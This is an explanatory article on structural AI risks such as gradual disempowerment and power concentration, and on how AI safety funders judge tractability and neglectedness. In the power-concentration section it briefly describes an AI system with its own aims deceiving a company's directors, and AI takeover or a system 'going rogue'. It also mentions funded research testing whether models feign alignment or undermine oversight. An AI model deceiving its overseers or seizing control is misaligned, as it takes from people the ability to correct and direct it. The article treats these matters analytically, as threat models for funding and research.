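# Tractability doubts and the funding of structural AI risks

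## Structural risk, gradual disempowerment and the funders concerned

A structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) arises from incentives and from the way AI changes institutions, rather than from one malfunction or one malicious user. The example that has drawn the most attention is a slow loss of human influence over companies, governments and culture, which could happen without anyone intending it, as the people who run them find it cheaper or safer to leave decisions to machines.

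Foundations and governments now spend large sums on making AI safe. Most of the money has gone to more clearly defined risks, such as a model behaving in ways its developers did not intend, or a criminal using one to build a weapon. A common explanation is that the more diffuse, structural risks are not tractable, which means roughly that extra money would not do much to reduce them. That may be true, but it may also be a belief that few people have checked. Judging it requires some knowledge of what the risks are, the argument for worrying about them, and who controls the funding.

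### Accidents, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s, most writing on AI risk divided harms into accidents and misuse. An accident is a harm caused by a system behaving in an unintended way, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Misuse is a harm caused by a person using a working system for a bad end, such as forging a video to disrupt an election. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes. They proposed looking further back, at how technology shapes the situations in which people make choices.

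Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state deters attack because it could still retaliate after an enemy's first strike. If AI became good enough at sifting sensor data for a rival to track the state's missile submarines, the state would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, before it lost the means to retaliate. A war could start this way even if no AI system took part in the fighting, nothing malfunctioned and no one acted with malice. They left open how plausible the scenario is.

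A risk is structural if one person behaving better would not reduce it. A calmer general in charge of the threatened submarines would still face pressure to escalate, because that pressure comes from the rival's new capability. By contrast, a more careful engineer prevents some accidents, and a forger without access to the software makes no forgeries.

Incentives also affect how engineers design machines. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, at a time when a new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the whole unit.

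The Uber case is a good argument for the structural perspective, but it fits the three-way division slightly awkwardly because it was an accident and incentives caused a good part of it. Most real failures mix incompetence, malice and incentives, and nobody has a rule for how large a part incentives must play before a failure counts as "structural". Grant totals therefore depend on how projects are classified, since a project on safety culture in AI companies could go under accidents or under structure.

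Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that structural risks would be hard to remedy. A single firm or country acting alone often fails to reduce such a risk, so people have to change their behaviour together. They need a shared definition of the problem, agreement on limits, the technical means to monitor compliance, and the political means to punish violations. A foundation can fund only parts of this, such as research on monitoring.

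### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) is the best-known structural argument about advanced AI. It describes how humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI system ever tried to take control. The paper reasons from incentives and historical comparisons and reports no experiment. Its conclusion depends on a chain of claims, several of which a sceptic could dispute.

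The argument starts from the premise that economies and governments have, on the whole, served human interests. Wars and pollution are exceptions, but over the long run people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this to two kinds of mechanism. Some are explicit, such as citizens voting and customers choosing what to buy. Others are by-products of dependence on people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, companies need workers, and songs and doctrines depend on people to take them up and pass them on. Nobody designed this dependence as a safeguard, but it works as one, because a ruler whose subjects starve or flee soon runs short of revenue and troops.

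If AI supplies the labour and the thinking, the need for people disappears, and so does the safeguard it provided. Votes and consumer choice would still exist, but they also depend partly on people's labour. People buy things with their wages, and voters who can also go on strike are harder to ignore. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, whose governments live on income from oil or other resources, depend little on taxing their citizens, and have often been less answerable to them. The comparison is suggestive but far from conclusive. Norway was a democracy well before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast an incentive that helped to sustain them. Whether they could outlast the loss of nearly all such incentives at once is probably the biggest open question in the argument.

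People would hand work over to machines because their competitors do. A trading firm that adopts a better machine gains on its rivals, and the rivals copy it. *Gradual disempowerment*, Cody Fenwick's 2025 profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that early adopters experience success rather than a loss of power. Human values can also lose influence over work without whole workforces being replaced at once. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more efficient but their output drifts away from what people working unaided would have produced, important work can become detached from human values even while humans are still employed to do it.

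Distrust of AI may not slow gradual disempowerment much. *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, written by a co-author of the 2025 paper about a year later, compares AI to a subordinate who is unreliable but too skilled to do without. The essay concedes that market forces reward trustworthy products when trustworthiness costs nothing extra.

Targets such as profit, economic growth and approval ratings are imperfect proxies for what is good for people. Human employees limit the resulting harm because their consciences and ties to their neighbours sometimes lead them to refuse orders. An AI system may pursue the same targets more ruthlessly, which is part of its competitive advantage.

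People can now use one part of society to correct drift in another, as when voters use the state to restrain a market. Kulveit and colleagues expect the drift to spread through those same connections. Companies that earn most of a country's income can press for the laws they prefer, and a government that depends on their taxes has little reason to resist. AI-generated media, tuned to hold attention, shape what voters believe and therefore what they ask of both companies and government. As people lose influence in each area, they have fewer ways to regain it in the others.

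*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing both meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic means of restoring it. This could happen while people are numerous and prosperous. Kulveit and colleagues regard such a loss as an existential catastrophe in itself, and one that could end in extinction. 80,000 Hours lists several grounds for doubt: advanced AI might help people to manage the transition, the loss of influence might stop well short of catastrophe, or a world run by benevolent machines might turn out nearly as good as the alternatives. The organisation says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to measure human influence and concede that nobody yet has a plausible plan for keeping it.

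### A board that cannot afford to disagree

One example in the 80,000 Hours profile is a company board that goes against its AI's advice and then sees the share price plummet.

A hypothetical freight company and its rivals all follow AI advice on prices, routes and depots. Competition leaves each firm with a profit of 5 pence on every pound of sales. The system recommends closing a depot that a small town depends on, but the directors want to keep it. At first, overriding the system in this and similar cases costs the company 1 penny per pound of sales. Profit falls to 4 pence and the shareholders complain, but the depot stays open. Ten years later, the systems are far better and the rivals have cut their prices accordingly. Overriding the system now costs 6 pence, so the company loses a penny on every pound of sales. Either the shareholders replace the directors or a competitor buys the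 firm, and either way the depot closes.

The board kept its legal power to overrule the system, but using that power became more expensive. A more obedient AI would not have helped, because the system would have complied if the directors had ordered it to keep the depot open, and the company would have lost the same 6 pence. Research on aligning AI systems with their operators' intentions, which receives much of the safety money, therefore does not by itself answer Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

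A law that protected depots at every freight company would help, because a cost that all rivals bear drives none of them out of business. But the government passing it would be competing with other governments for the same companies, and its ministers may be taking advice from similar AI systems. Real firms, however, often have more slack than the invented one, since loyal customers or patient owners can let a board accept lower profits for years to keep what it values. The example also fails if the AI's advice is not reliably better than the directors' own judgment.

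### Power concentration and AI takeover

Nobody seizes power in the freight company story, but changing one detail would make it illustrate a different danger. If the chief executive secretly trained the system to favour her own interests, the board would lose power to a person. This is power concentration, the use of AI by a small group to gain control over everyone else. If the system instead had aims of its own and deceived the directors to get its way, that would be a small-scale version of AI takeover, in which AI systems "seize power" (Bales, 2024, *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*).

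Extreme power concentration and gradual disempowerment overlap. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (80,000 Hours, 2025) sees no clean distinction between humans holding power and AI holding power, since many scenarios involve some of both. The forces that could disempower everyone could also disempower all but a few people. However, under Hadshar's definition of power concentration, some humans hold power even in the extreme case, whereas gradual disempowerment includes outcomes in which no human is in charge. Her definition also includes sudden, deliberate acts, such as a coup by a faction that controls military AI. Some readers of Kulveit and colleagues find much of the drift towards disempowerment believable but expect it to stop once a few people own everything.

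Takeover and gradual disempowerment can also happen together. The co-author's retrospective essay, *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, places them on a spectrum. At one end people hand over power to AI, at the other AI suddenly takes it, and reckless or negligent handovers fall in between. According to the essay, one of the most likely outcomes is that competition pushes companies to delegate more and to race towards superintelligence at the same time, until one of the systems they build goes rogue.

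The distinctions matter in practice to a funder. Power concentration has beneficiaries whom an investigator could identify, and 80,000 Hours rates some countermeasures as quite tractable, including audits of AI systems and better internal security at AI companies. Those audits would catch the scheming chief executive but would not help with the honest board and its expensive depot, because that board's AI has no secret loyalty to find.

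### The funders

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest private funder of AI safety. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 across technical safety research, security and the training of new people, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The descriptions below draw largely on the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that Manifund, a smaller grantmaker, keeps up to date.

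- Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until its announcement of November 2025, gives away mainly the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds in which part-time recommenders advise on the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and since 2026 also on Moskovitz's.
- Longview Philanthropy chiefly advises wealthy donors on where to give, and runs some funds of its own.
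- The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, is a newcomer whose programme on "AI resilience" covers biological and computer security, the safety of models and the effects of AI on young people.
- The UK AI Security Institute, the main government example, is a British state body that studies the risks of advanced AI and hosts the Alignment Project, a pooled research fund.

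These five opinions are not independent. Moskovitz's money flows through two of the funders, and Coefficient Giving helped pay Longview's running costs in its early years. OpenAI, the company, is among the backers of the Alignment Project. 80,000 Hours, which has published profiles of both gradual disempowerment and power concentration, names Coefficient Giving as its largest funder. If a few people at the centre of this network doubt that a problem is tractable, their doubt can affect far more money than they personally control.

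## What tractability means and how funders estimate it

In its technical sense, tractability is the share of a problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve. It is one of three factors that together determine how much good an extra dollar does. A funder who calls a problem intractable may be using the word more broadly, to mean that nothing would work, that there is nobody to hire, or that no one could tell afterwards whether the money had helped.

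### The three factors

Importance is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem receives now. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* sets out the definitions in a form that lets them multiply:

- Importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
- Neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

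The share solved and the proportional increase cancel, which leaves good done per extra dollar. The formula is true by definition, so any mistakes come from the numbers a funder puts into it.

Coefficient Giving created the framework, and 80,000 Hours later attached numbers to it. Before 2017, 80,000 Hours scored tractability, which it calls solvability, by qualitative judgement. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017) redefined it as the percentage of a problem that people would expect to solve by doubling the resources spent on it. The scoring table in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives 8 points if a doubling would solve 100% of the problem, 6 if it would solve 10%, and so on down to 0 for 0.01%. These are expected values, so a 10% chance of solving the whole problem scores the same as solving 10% of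 it with certainty.

Two invented problems show how the factors trade off.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Importance (units of good from solving all of it) | 100 | 50 |
| Current funding | $200m | $5m |
| Share solved by doubling the funding | 1% | 0.1% |
| Good done by the doubling | 1 unit | 0.05 units |
| Good done per extra $1m | 0.005 units | 0.01 units |

Problem B is half as important as Problem A and a tenth as tractable, but a dollar spent on it does twice as much good because doubling its funding costs $5m instead of $200m. A funder who compared the two on tractability alone would wrongly choose Problem A.

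The margin is small, though: a twofold advantage is only 0.6 of a point on the logarithmic scales that 80,000 Hours uses. The organisation treats a gap of 3 points or less as a close call and is reasonably confident only at 4 points, a hundredfold difference. It also considers solvability typically the hardest factor to score, because doing so requires predicting the future. Halving the guess for problem B would eliminate its lead.

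If nothing anyone could do would help with problem B, its tractability is zero, and so is the whole product, however important and neglected the problem is. Usually the funder does not know whether tractability is zero. If there is a probability p that useful work is possible, and the table's figures hold when it is, problem B offers an expected p × 0.01 units per $1m, which still beats problem A if p is above one half. A suspicion that there might be nothing to do therefore does not settle the choice, which depends on how strong the suspicion is. The scoring table is little help here, because even its lowest row assumes that a doubling solves 0.01% of the problem.

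For well-studied problems such as malaria, funders can estimate tractability from what earlier spending achieved. Where a solution needs new techniques, 80,000 Hours relies on judgement calls, ideally informed by a survey of experts. It looks for proven interventions, unproven ones that could be tested cheaply, a good track record in a related field, and long shots with a very large payoff. It built the framework partly for fields with no known intervention, where ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis has nothing to evaluate. The lack of a known intervention does not by itself make a problem's tractability score zero.

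Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) words the test differently, preferring causes with "clear ways additional resources could drive results". Whether a path is clear depends on the funder's understanding as well as on the problem, so a diffuse risk could fail this test and still score reasonably well on the 80,000 Hours definition. Coefficient Giving now gives tractability somewhat less weight than it did in its early years because it found tractability hard to assess over the medium term. Its main example is the campaign to relax American zoning rules to allow more homes. Earlier reformers had repeatedly lost to well-organised homeowners, but the movement Coefficient Giving funded later won major reforms in California and New York City. Although this is a funder describing one of its own successes, it does show that a problem can look intractable for years before reformers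 make progress.

### Readiness, measurement and credit

A project is shovel-ready if people could use money well at once. Coefficient Giving holds off entering some fields until it finds the right person to lead its work there, which can delay money for a field with many solvable problems. Recruitment and planning can remove such obstacles. *Why we need more shovel-ready AI notkilleveryoneism* (the last word means research aimed at preventing AI from killing everyone) urges people to write proposals for very large projects before a large increase in funding arrives. Otherwise, a funder may wait for good proposals while the people who could write them wait for funding. It is also common for a project to be shovel-ready but not tractable. For example, a charity could print leaflets tomorrow, but they may solve nothing.

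Measurability is a separate matter. *Feedback from where* criticises organisations for tracking what they can easily count. The Against Malaria Foundation counts the nets it distributes rather than the change in malaria in those areas, and 80,000 Hours counts advice calls and changes of career plan rather than what its advisees eventually achieve. Counting nets is defensible because trials have shown that nets prevent malaria. The link between an advice call and a better world is much weaker. A funder that insists on good measurements will favour problems like malaria even if money would achieve more elsewhere.

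Funders also like results that they can trace to a grant. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written in late 2020 by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gives an unusually clear example. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the spread of nuclear weapons. The people who wrote its report briefed the US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a bill later that year to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their arsenals. Nunn said the report had an "astounding effect" on him and his colleagues. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

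Even here, it is uncertain how much credit the grant deserves. According to a memoir that Open Philanthropy quotes in a footnote, the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when the briefing took place. The grant may have sped the bill up or improved it rather than caused it. Credit would be far harder to assign for a risk that involves companies, governments and media at once. This is awkward for a foundation that has to report to donors, but it does not make the risk harder to reduce.

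### Problems of unknown difficulty

Nobody knows, even to within a factor of ten, how much work it would take to preserve human influence over a largely automated economy. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, worked out how to value research on problems of this sort. The groundwork is in a companion essay, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. It assumes that each problem has a threshold: spend that much and the problem is solved, spend less and nothing happens. Since nobody knows even the threshold's order of magnitude, the essay spreads the probability evenly across orders of magnitude, between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. The threshold is then as likely to lie between $1m and $10m as between $10m and $100m. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is

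ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This chance rises by the same amount every time z doubles, a pattern called logarithmic returns. Going from $5m to $10m helps as much as going from $50m to $100m, at a tenth of the cost. That is the reason for measuring tractability in doublings.

Suppose that spending has reached z without success, and that the probability of success by the time it reaches y is p. The chance that one more dollar solves the problem is p ÷ (z × ln(y/z)). Multiplying this by the benefit B of a solution gives a product of importance (B), neglectedness (1/z) and tractability (p ÷ ln(y/z)). Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce this framework and took the match as some evidence that the framework is sound.

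Because of the logarithm, large disagreements about how hard a problem might be have a much smaller effect on estimates of its tractability. If one expert thinks y is ten times what people have spent so far and another thinks it is a million times as much, ln(y/z) is 2.3 for the first and 13.8 for the second, so their estimates of tractability differ only sixfold. p matters far more. For a perpetual motion machine, p is close to zero, so tractability is too. Cotton-Barratt adds that the even spread is badly wrong for something like sending people to other stars, which may be possible one day but certainly won't be achieved by the next doubling of effort.

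His worked example is nuclear fusion, using a version of the formula that measures neglectedness by annual spending. He assumed spending of $5 billion a year, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reached 100 times the amount so far. These figures give about $22 of benefit per dollar. Because they were so rough, he concluded only that the world may be underinvesting in fusion and that a more careful calculation might be worthwhile.

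In the same model, a small field's failure to find an answer is only weak evidence that the problem is insoluble. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a problem will be solved at some point during the next ten-thousandfold increase in total spending, and that otherwise it is insoluble. If total spending then grows tenfold without a solution, the probability that the problem is soluble falls only from 50% to 43%. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a related ambiguity, in which an approach may fail because the idea was bad or because the problem is hard.

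Assuming logarithmic returns is reasonable for someone who knows almost nothing about a problem, but knowing more can justify dropping the assumption. When Covid-19 appeared, raising vaccine spending from $1m to $2m would have achieved next to nothing, because no one can develop a vaccine and deliver it to billions of people for that sum. Early spending on an international AI agreement that works only if every major power joins could likewise achieve little unless it attracts more funding. The model also assumes that problems stay solved, but competitive pressure to hand decisions to machines would return every year, so even a successful safeguard might need permanent upkeep.

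Cotton-Barratt argues that returns are roughly logarithmic for whole fields as well as single problems, provided that the difficulties of the problems span several orders of magnitude, harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and no single discovery dwarfs the others. He accepts that the approximation can break down near the beginning of a field. This matters here because 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that probably around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and that the number working on many other risks is in the tens. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* raises a deeper worry, that a similar model of research largely assumes its conclusion. In that model, the promise of different ideas ranges over many orders of magnitude because people pick the easiest gains first.

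### The hundredfold range

Thomas Kwa has used logarithmic returns to argue that problems differ less in tractability than people suppose. In his baseline case, doubling the resources spent on a problem would solve 10% of it. If a problem were ten times less tractable, a doubling would solve only 1%, and solving 10% would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the present resources. Kwa thinks that most problems that can be solved at all are easier than this. For example, a thousand times the resources would give people a much better than 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be solved completely by one doubling, and such problems are rare. Most problems should therefore fall within a factor of ten of the baseline in either direction, a hundredfold range. By comparison, the tables that 80,000 Hours uses span a factor of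 a million for neglectedness and a hundred million for importance.

If Kwa is right, low tractability is seldom reason enough to pass over an enormous and neglected problem. But he makes an exception for problems that nobody has a plan for solving. Physicists do not research teleportation, because even if the laws of nature allow it, nobody knows where to begin. Since Kulveit and colleagues admit that no plausible plan exists yet, a sceptic can argue that the exception covers gradual disempowerment. The hundredfold range cannot settle that dispute, because it applies only to problems that someone knows how to start on.

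It is also easy to misuse. A funder considering a $1m study of how company boards use AI advice could describe the problem as poor use of AI advice by boards, which is of modest importance, or as the loss of human influence over civilisation, which might be a thousand times more important. If tractability can fall by at most a hundredfold, the broader description makes the same study look at least ten times more valuable. Funders can avoid this error by counting only the part of the problem that the study could affect. Narrow definitions can also mislead, and 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than the broad ones that contain them.

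Trevor Levin, in *tlevin's quick takes*, would avoid much of this by asking directly what the next dollar would achieve. He thinks neglectedness is only a rough guide to tractability at current funding levels, and that splitting one hard question into two often makes it harder. This is good advice for a funder with many proposals to assess. In a field with few proposals, someone first has to come up with projects worth assessing, and the estimate will depend heavily on how well they do that.

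### Hits-based giving

A funder can also accept that most of its grants will fail. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* treats a $1m grant with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 premature deaths as just as promising as a $1m grant that would certainly prevent 500. The policy goes back to *Hits-based giving*, in which Karnofsky (2016) was willing to support work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. He also did not require strong evidence or expert consensus, since an idea with both has probably found funding already.

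The same arithmetic applies to problem B in the table. A $5m programme with a 95% chance of achieving nothing and a 5% chance of solving 2% of the problem would solve 0.1% of it in expectation, the same figure that made problem B the better buy. A hits-based funder therefore cannot turn down such a programme just because it will probably fail.

How often hits occur is less clear. The usual historical examples, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which people credit with saving about a billion lives, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill, are famous because they worked. Karnofsky acknowledged possible survivorship bias in a footnote to the Open Philanthropy essay, though he thought there were not many comparable philanthropists to choose from. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, proposed a study to estimate the hit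 rate and offered $1,500 to have it done. Coefficient Giving now publishes some disappointments alongside its successes, but too few of either to establish a hit rate. Its support for genetic methods of controlling malaria has advanced the science but has not yet saved lives, and the pandemic-preparedness advocacy it funded after Covid-19 failed to secure most of the money it sought.

Hits-based giving can justify spending on a problem with no known solution. Karnofsky thought a goal that seems nearly impossible is often worth pursuing, because it may turn out to be far more achievable than it first appears. But Coefficient Giving wants clear goals and a clear strategy, and does not fund a project if it is unsure what success would look like. When it first backed David Baker's protein-design laboratory in 2017, nobody knew whether machine learning would work there, but chemists could test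 whether a designed protein behaved as intended. No one has an equally good test of whether people still steer their institutions. A funder could instead pay for a smaller step with a recognisable result, such as a reliable measure of how often officials overrule AI advice, although the measure's value would depend on how people used it.

A grant can also leave the world worse off. A comment on *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, an essay that applies ideas from venture capital to charity, points out that companies differ in this respect, because they are rarely worth less than nothing to their shareholders. In Open Philanthropy's example, a $1m grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, is worth 40 units in expectation. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, it is worth only 20, and each expected unit of benefit costs twice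 as much.

Open Philanthropy thought that tighter AI regulation in America and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, but might instead shift development to countries with lower safety standards. It had met this kind of doubt more often in AI governance than in technical alignment research. Some reluctance to fund governance work therefore came from uncertainty about whether success would be good, which estimates of tractability cannot resolve.

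## What counts as neglect, and what philanthropic records show up to early 2025

The value of the next dollar also depends on how much money a problem already receives. In 2024, structural AI risks received between tens of thousands of dollars and several million, depending on what one counts.

### Defining neglect

Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, the annual review of what was then Open Philanthropy, calls problems neglected if they get "little attention from others, especially other philanthropists, relative to their importance". Most people use the word this way, but importance is already a separate factor in the three-factor formula, so a funder who scores a problem as neglected partly because it is important counts importance twice. In the formula, neglectedness depends only on the resources that now go to the problem.

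Resources can mean money or people, and the 80,000 Hours estimates for AI risks are headcounts. A politics professor whose university pays her to spend a year studying how automation affects democracy adds one person to a headcount but nothing to a total of philanthropic grants. Money is the more convenient unit for a funder, but counting only grants makes a field of salaried academics look more neglected than it is.

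It is harder to decide how to count neighbouring fields. People worked on democracy, labour rights and competition law long before anyone worried about advanced AI, and some of that work would help. A trade union that wins the right to be consulted about automation may slow the handover of decisions to machines, even if it has never considered gradual disempowerment. But strikes work because employers need workers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. It seems sensible to weight such work by how much it would reduce the risk. But the weight is a guess, and the neighbouring fields are so large that the guess can determine most of the total.

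Problem B from the earlier table received $5m. Suppose that neighbouring fields spend $1 billion and that 1% of it is relevant. Counting that $10m raises the problem's funding to $15m. The wider count doesn't change how much good an extra dollar does, but doubling the funding now means finding another $15m instead of another $5m. That ought to solve more of the problem, so the funder should raise the estimate of tractability too. If the funder still assumed that doubling would solve 0.1% of the problem, the estimated good done per extra $1m would fall from 0.01 units to 0.0033, and Problem A would appear to be the better buy. The funder should therefore use the same count, wide or narrow, to estimate both neglectedness and tractability.

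### Labels and contents

Three grants show how much the answer depends on whether one goes by a grant's label or by the work it pays for.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $64,000 for the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group. By its label, this is a grant for alignment research, but the group went on to lead the work by Kulveit and colleagues, so some of the money probably paid for work on structural risk. The record doesn't show this because it gives the purpose only as general support.

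The second grant has the opposite problem. *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* describes a call for proposals from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. One of the 13 projects it funded, at the Center for AI Safety, will commission research on safeguards that outsiders cannot easily remove from openly released models. The institute reasons that open models could reduce the power of a few large companies, provided people cannot use the models to cause harm. The grant is labelled as work on power concentration, but a classifier who looked at the research itself would probably file it under misuse.

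A count limited to AI safety funders would miss the third grant. In November 2023 the Ford Foundation approved $200,000 for the AI Policy and Governance Working Group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, to develop policy on both "near- and long-term harms". Ford files the grant under "Technology". The same problem arises with the European AI & Society Fund's *Call for proposals* (2024), which offered fellowships of up to $70,000 on AI and market power. Such work clearly bears on power concentration, but its relevance to gradual disempowerment depends on whether a more competitive AI industry would slow or speed up the handover of decisions to AI.

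For neighbouring fields, the Future of Life Institute discouraged proposals that merely extended existing measures against concentrated power without responding to what AI changes, as well as proposals that dismissed the rapid growth in AI's abilities. This rule is reasonable for choosing grants but too strict for measuring neglect, because an old competition law can still restrain an AI company.

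### The scope of the governance call

Open Philanthropy launched its first open call for AI governance proposals in 2024. The call closed in January 2026, after the foundation had become Coefficient Giving, and some of the wording may have changed in between. The *Request for Proposals* gives two examples of how AI could cause catastrophic harm: malicious people could misuse it, or humans could lose control of powerful systems designed to act autonomously.

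Coefficient Giving then says it is focusing on potential catastrophic risks "of the sort described above", though it accepts that a wide range of projects might improve outcomes as society adopts AI. If "sort" refers to the scale of the harm, gradual disempowerment qualifies, because Kulveit and colleagues regard it as an existential catastrophe. If it refers to misuse and loss of control over particular systems, the freight company's obedient AI does not qualify. The list of ineligible subjects favours the first reading, since it excludes governance work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks and does not mention structural causes. But an applicant reading quickly might well have chosen the second reading.

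The six subject areas also leave some room:

- technical tools for governance, such as model evaluations and the security of model weights
- detailed proposals for government policy
- policies for the leading AI companies
- international governance
- law, including liability and antitrust
- strategic analysis and threat modelling, meaning research into how a catastrophe might come about

A theoretical paper on gradual disempowerment would have fitted easily into the last area. A study of how company boards use AI advice might also have fitted, if its designers could connect it to a catastrophe. A programme to retrain displaced workers would almost certainly have been too far from Coefficient Giving's concerns, although it was willing to consider exceptional proposals outside the six areas.

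Coefficient Giving cites the kind and scale of the harm when setting these limits, and does not give low tractability as a reason for excluding the wider work. Tractability may still have had an indirect effect, because applicants had to offer a plausible theory of change (the steps by which a grant is expected to reduce a harm), which is difficult to write for a problem with no known solution.

Coefficient Giving also usually preferred initial grants of $200,000 to $2m a year and thought that other funders should ideally support anything smaller. The $64,000 for the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group would have been well below that range. People with small exploratory projects, which are common in a new field, therefore had reason to look elsewhere first. The call's scope also affected other philanthropists' giving, because Coefficient Giving offered to share applications with more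 than 20 of them.

### The technical calls of 2025

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety research offered roughly $40m over five months, with a deadline in April. It listed 21 research areas in five clusters. Researchers could apply for funding to search for inputs that make a model misbehave, to test whether a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, or to find out what a model's internal activity represents. None of the areas covers the effects of AI on institutions or society.

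The omission is striking because Open Philanthropy began with much the same picture of the future as Kulveit and colleagues. Its first motivation for the call was that AI might soon automate most of the tasks of knowledge workers and gain "important influence in economic, governmental, or military activities". It acknowledged that such a future held a number of risks, but concentrated on the risk that an AI might accidentally develop goals that conflict with those of its developers and users. Its second motivation was that today's safety techniques might fail on systems far more capable than people. Even if the freight company's AI passed every test this research produced, the depot would still close.

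The absence of a societal area from the list is weak evidence that anyone at Open Philanthropy had considered such work and judged it hopeless, because there are other possible explanations. Open Philanthropy addressed the call to machine-learning researchers, and a political scientist would have looked at the governance call instead. It warned that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and did not rank research by importance. It also referred applicants to other funders, including the British government's Systemic AI Safety grants.

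One of the 21 areas in Open Philanthropy's detailed guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), came close to covering structural risks. It invites conceptual work on risks from powerful AI, including work that identifies a neglected way AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* fits that description fairly well. But Open Philanthropy set a high bar for this area and encouraged applicants with more than one idea to choose a different one.

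The guide gives two reasons for caution: the topic has had an "intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and the foundation might lack the expertise to recognise useful proposals. The first is a doubt about tractability in a funder's own words, but the warning comes directly after a passage on the nature of agency and intelligence and may apply only to that. Even if it covers the whole area, it is a doubt about abstract research on powerful AI. A funder could share it and still be quite hopeful about, say, a survey of how often officials overrule AI advice.

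A companion call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations, stopped taking applications in April 2025. It sought tests of whether AI agents could automate AI research, master unfamiliar adversarial environments, undermine human oversight or carry out cyberattacks. Open Philanthropy would consider other abilities if applicants could show that a catastrophe required them. It preferred tests of specific dangerous abilities to tests of general ones. This makes sense for hacking but suits gradual disempowerment poorly, because gradual disempowerment need not involve any single dangerous ability. People would hand over decisions because AI is good at ordinary work such as pricing, planning and drafting.

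In 2025 Open Philanthropy's broader description of its AI programme listed severe risks from "misuse, accidents, or drastic societal change" and included the aim of helping society prepare for major advances in AI. Structural risk was so within the programme's stated remit, although the technical calls did not cover it.

### What the grant records show

Nobody has published a total for structural work funded by Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, in this period. The closest available source is *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a forum post based on a few hours spent sorting Open Philanthropy's grants database. The post gives totals for technical safety grants, excluding evaluations, of $62.1m in 2022 and $43.4m in 2023, and projects $10.8m for 2024. Evaluations and benchmarks made up 68% of the $28m that the database showed for 2024 at the time. Berger's review later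 put spending on benchmarks for AI agents that year at roughly $25m, which is more than the $19m or so implied by the post, perhaps because the post came out before the end of the year.

The post's categories include interpretability, robustness, value alignment, forecasting and the training of new researchers, but none covers the effects of AI on society. Such grants may still have been made, because the author set policy grants aside without breaking them down, and these would most likely include any structural work. The author also classified most grants by name alone and warned of errors. The figures do show a sharp shift within technical safety towards measuring what models can do.

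Berger (2024) reported in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that the foundation gave more than $750m a year in total. The $43.4m for technical safety in 2023 was less than 6% of that, so even the favoured parts of AI safety received a modest share of its funding.

Some of Open Philanthropy's other spending may count as structural work. In 2024 it ran a funding call on the real-world impacts of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Berger mentions that one focus was how scientists use them. Open Philanthropy also gave the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, $6m to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, who allocated it to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. The database lists this grant under risks from advanced AI, but the entry does not specify whether any of the money paid for work on institutions.

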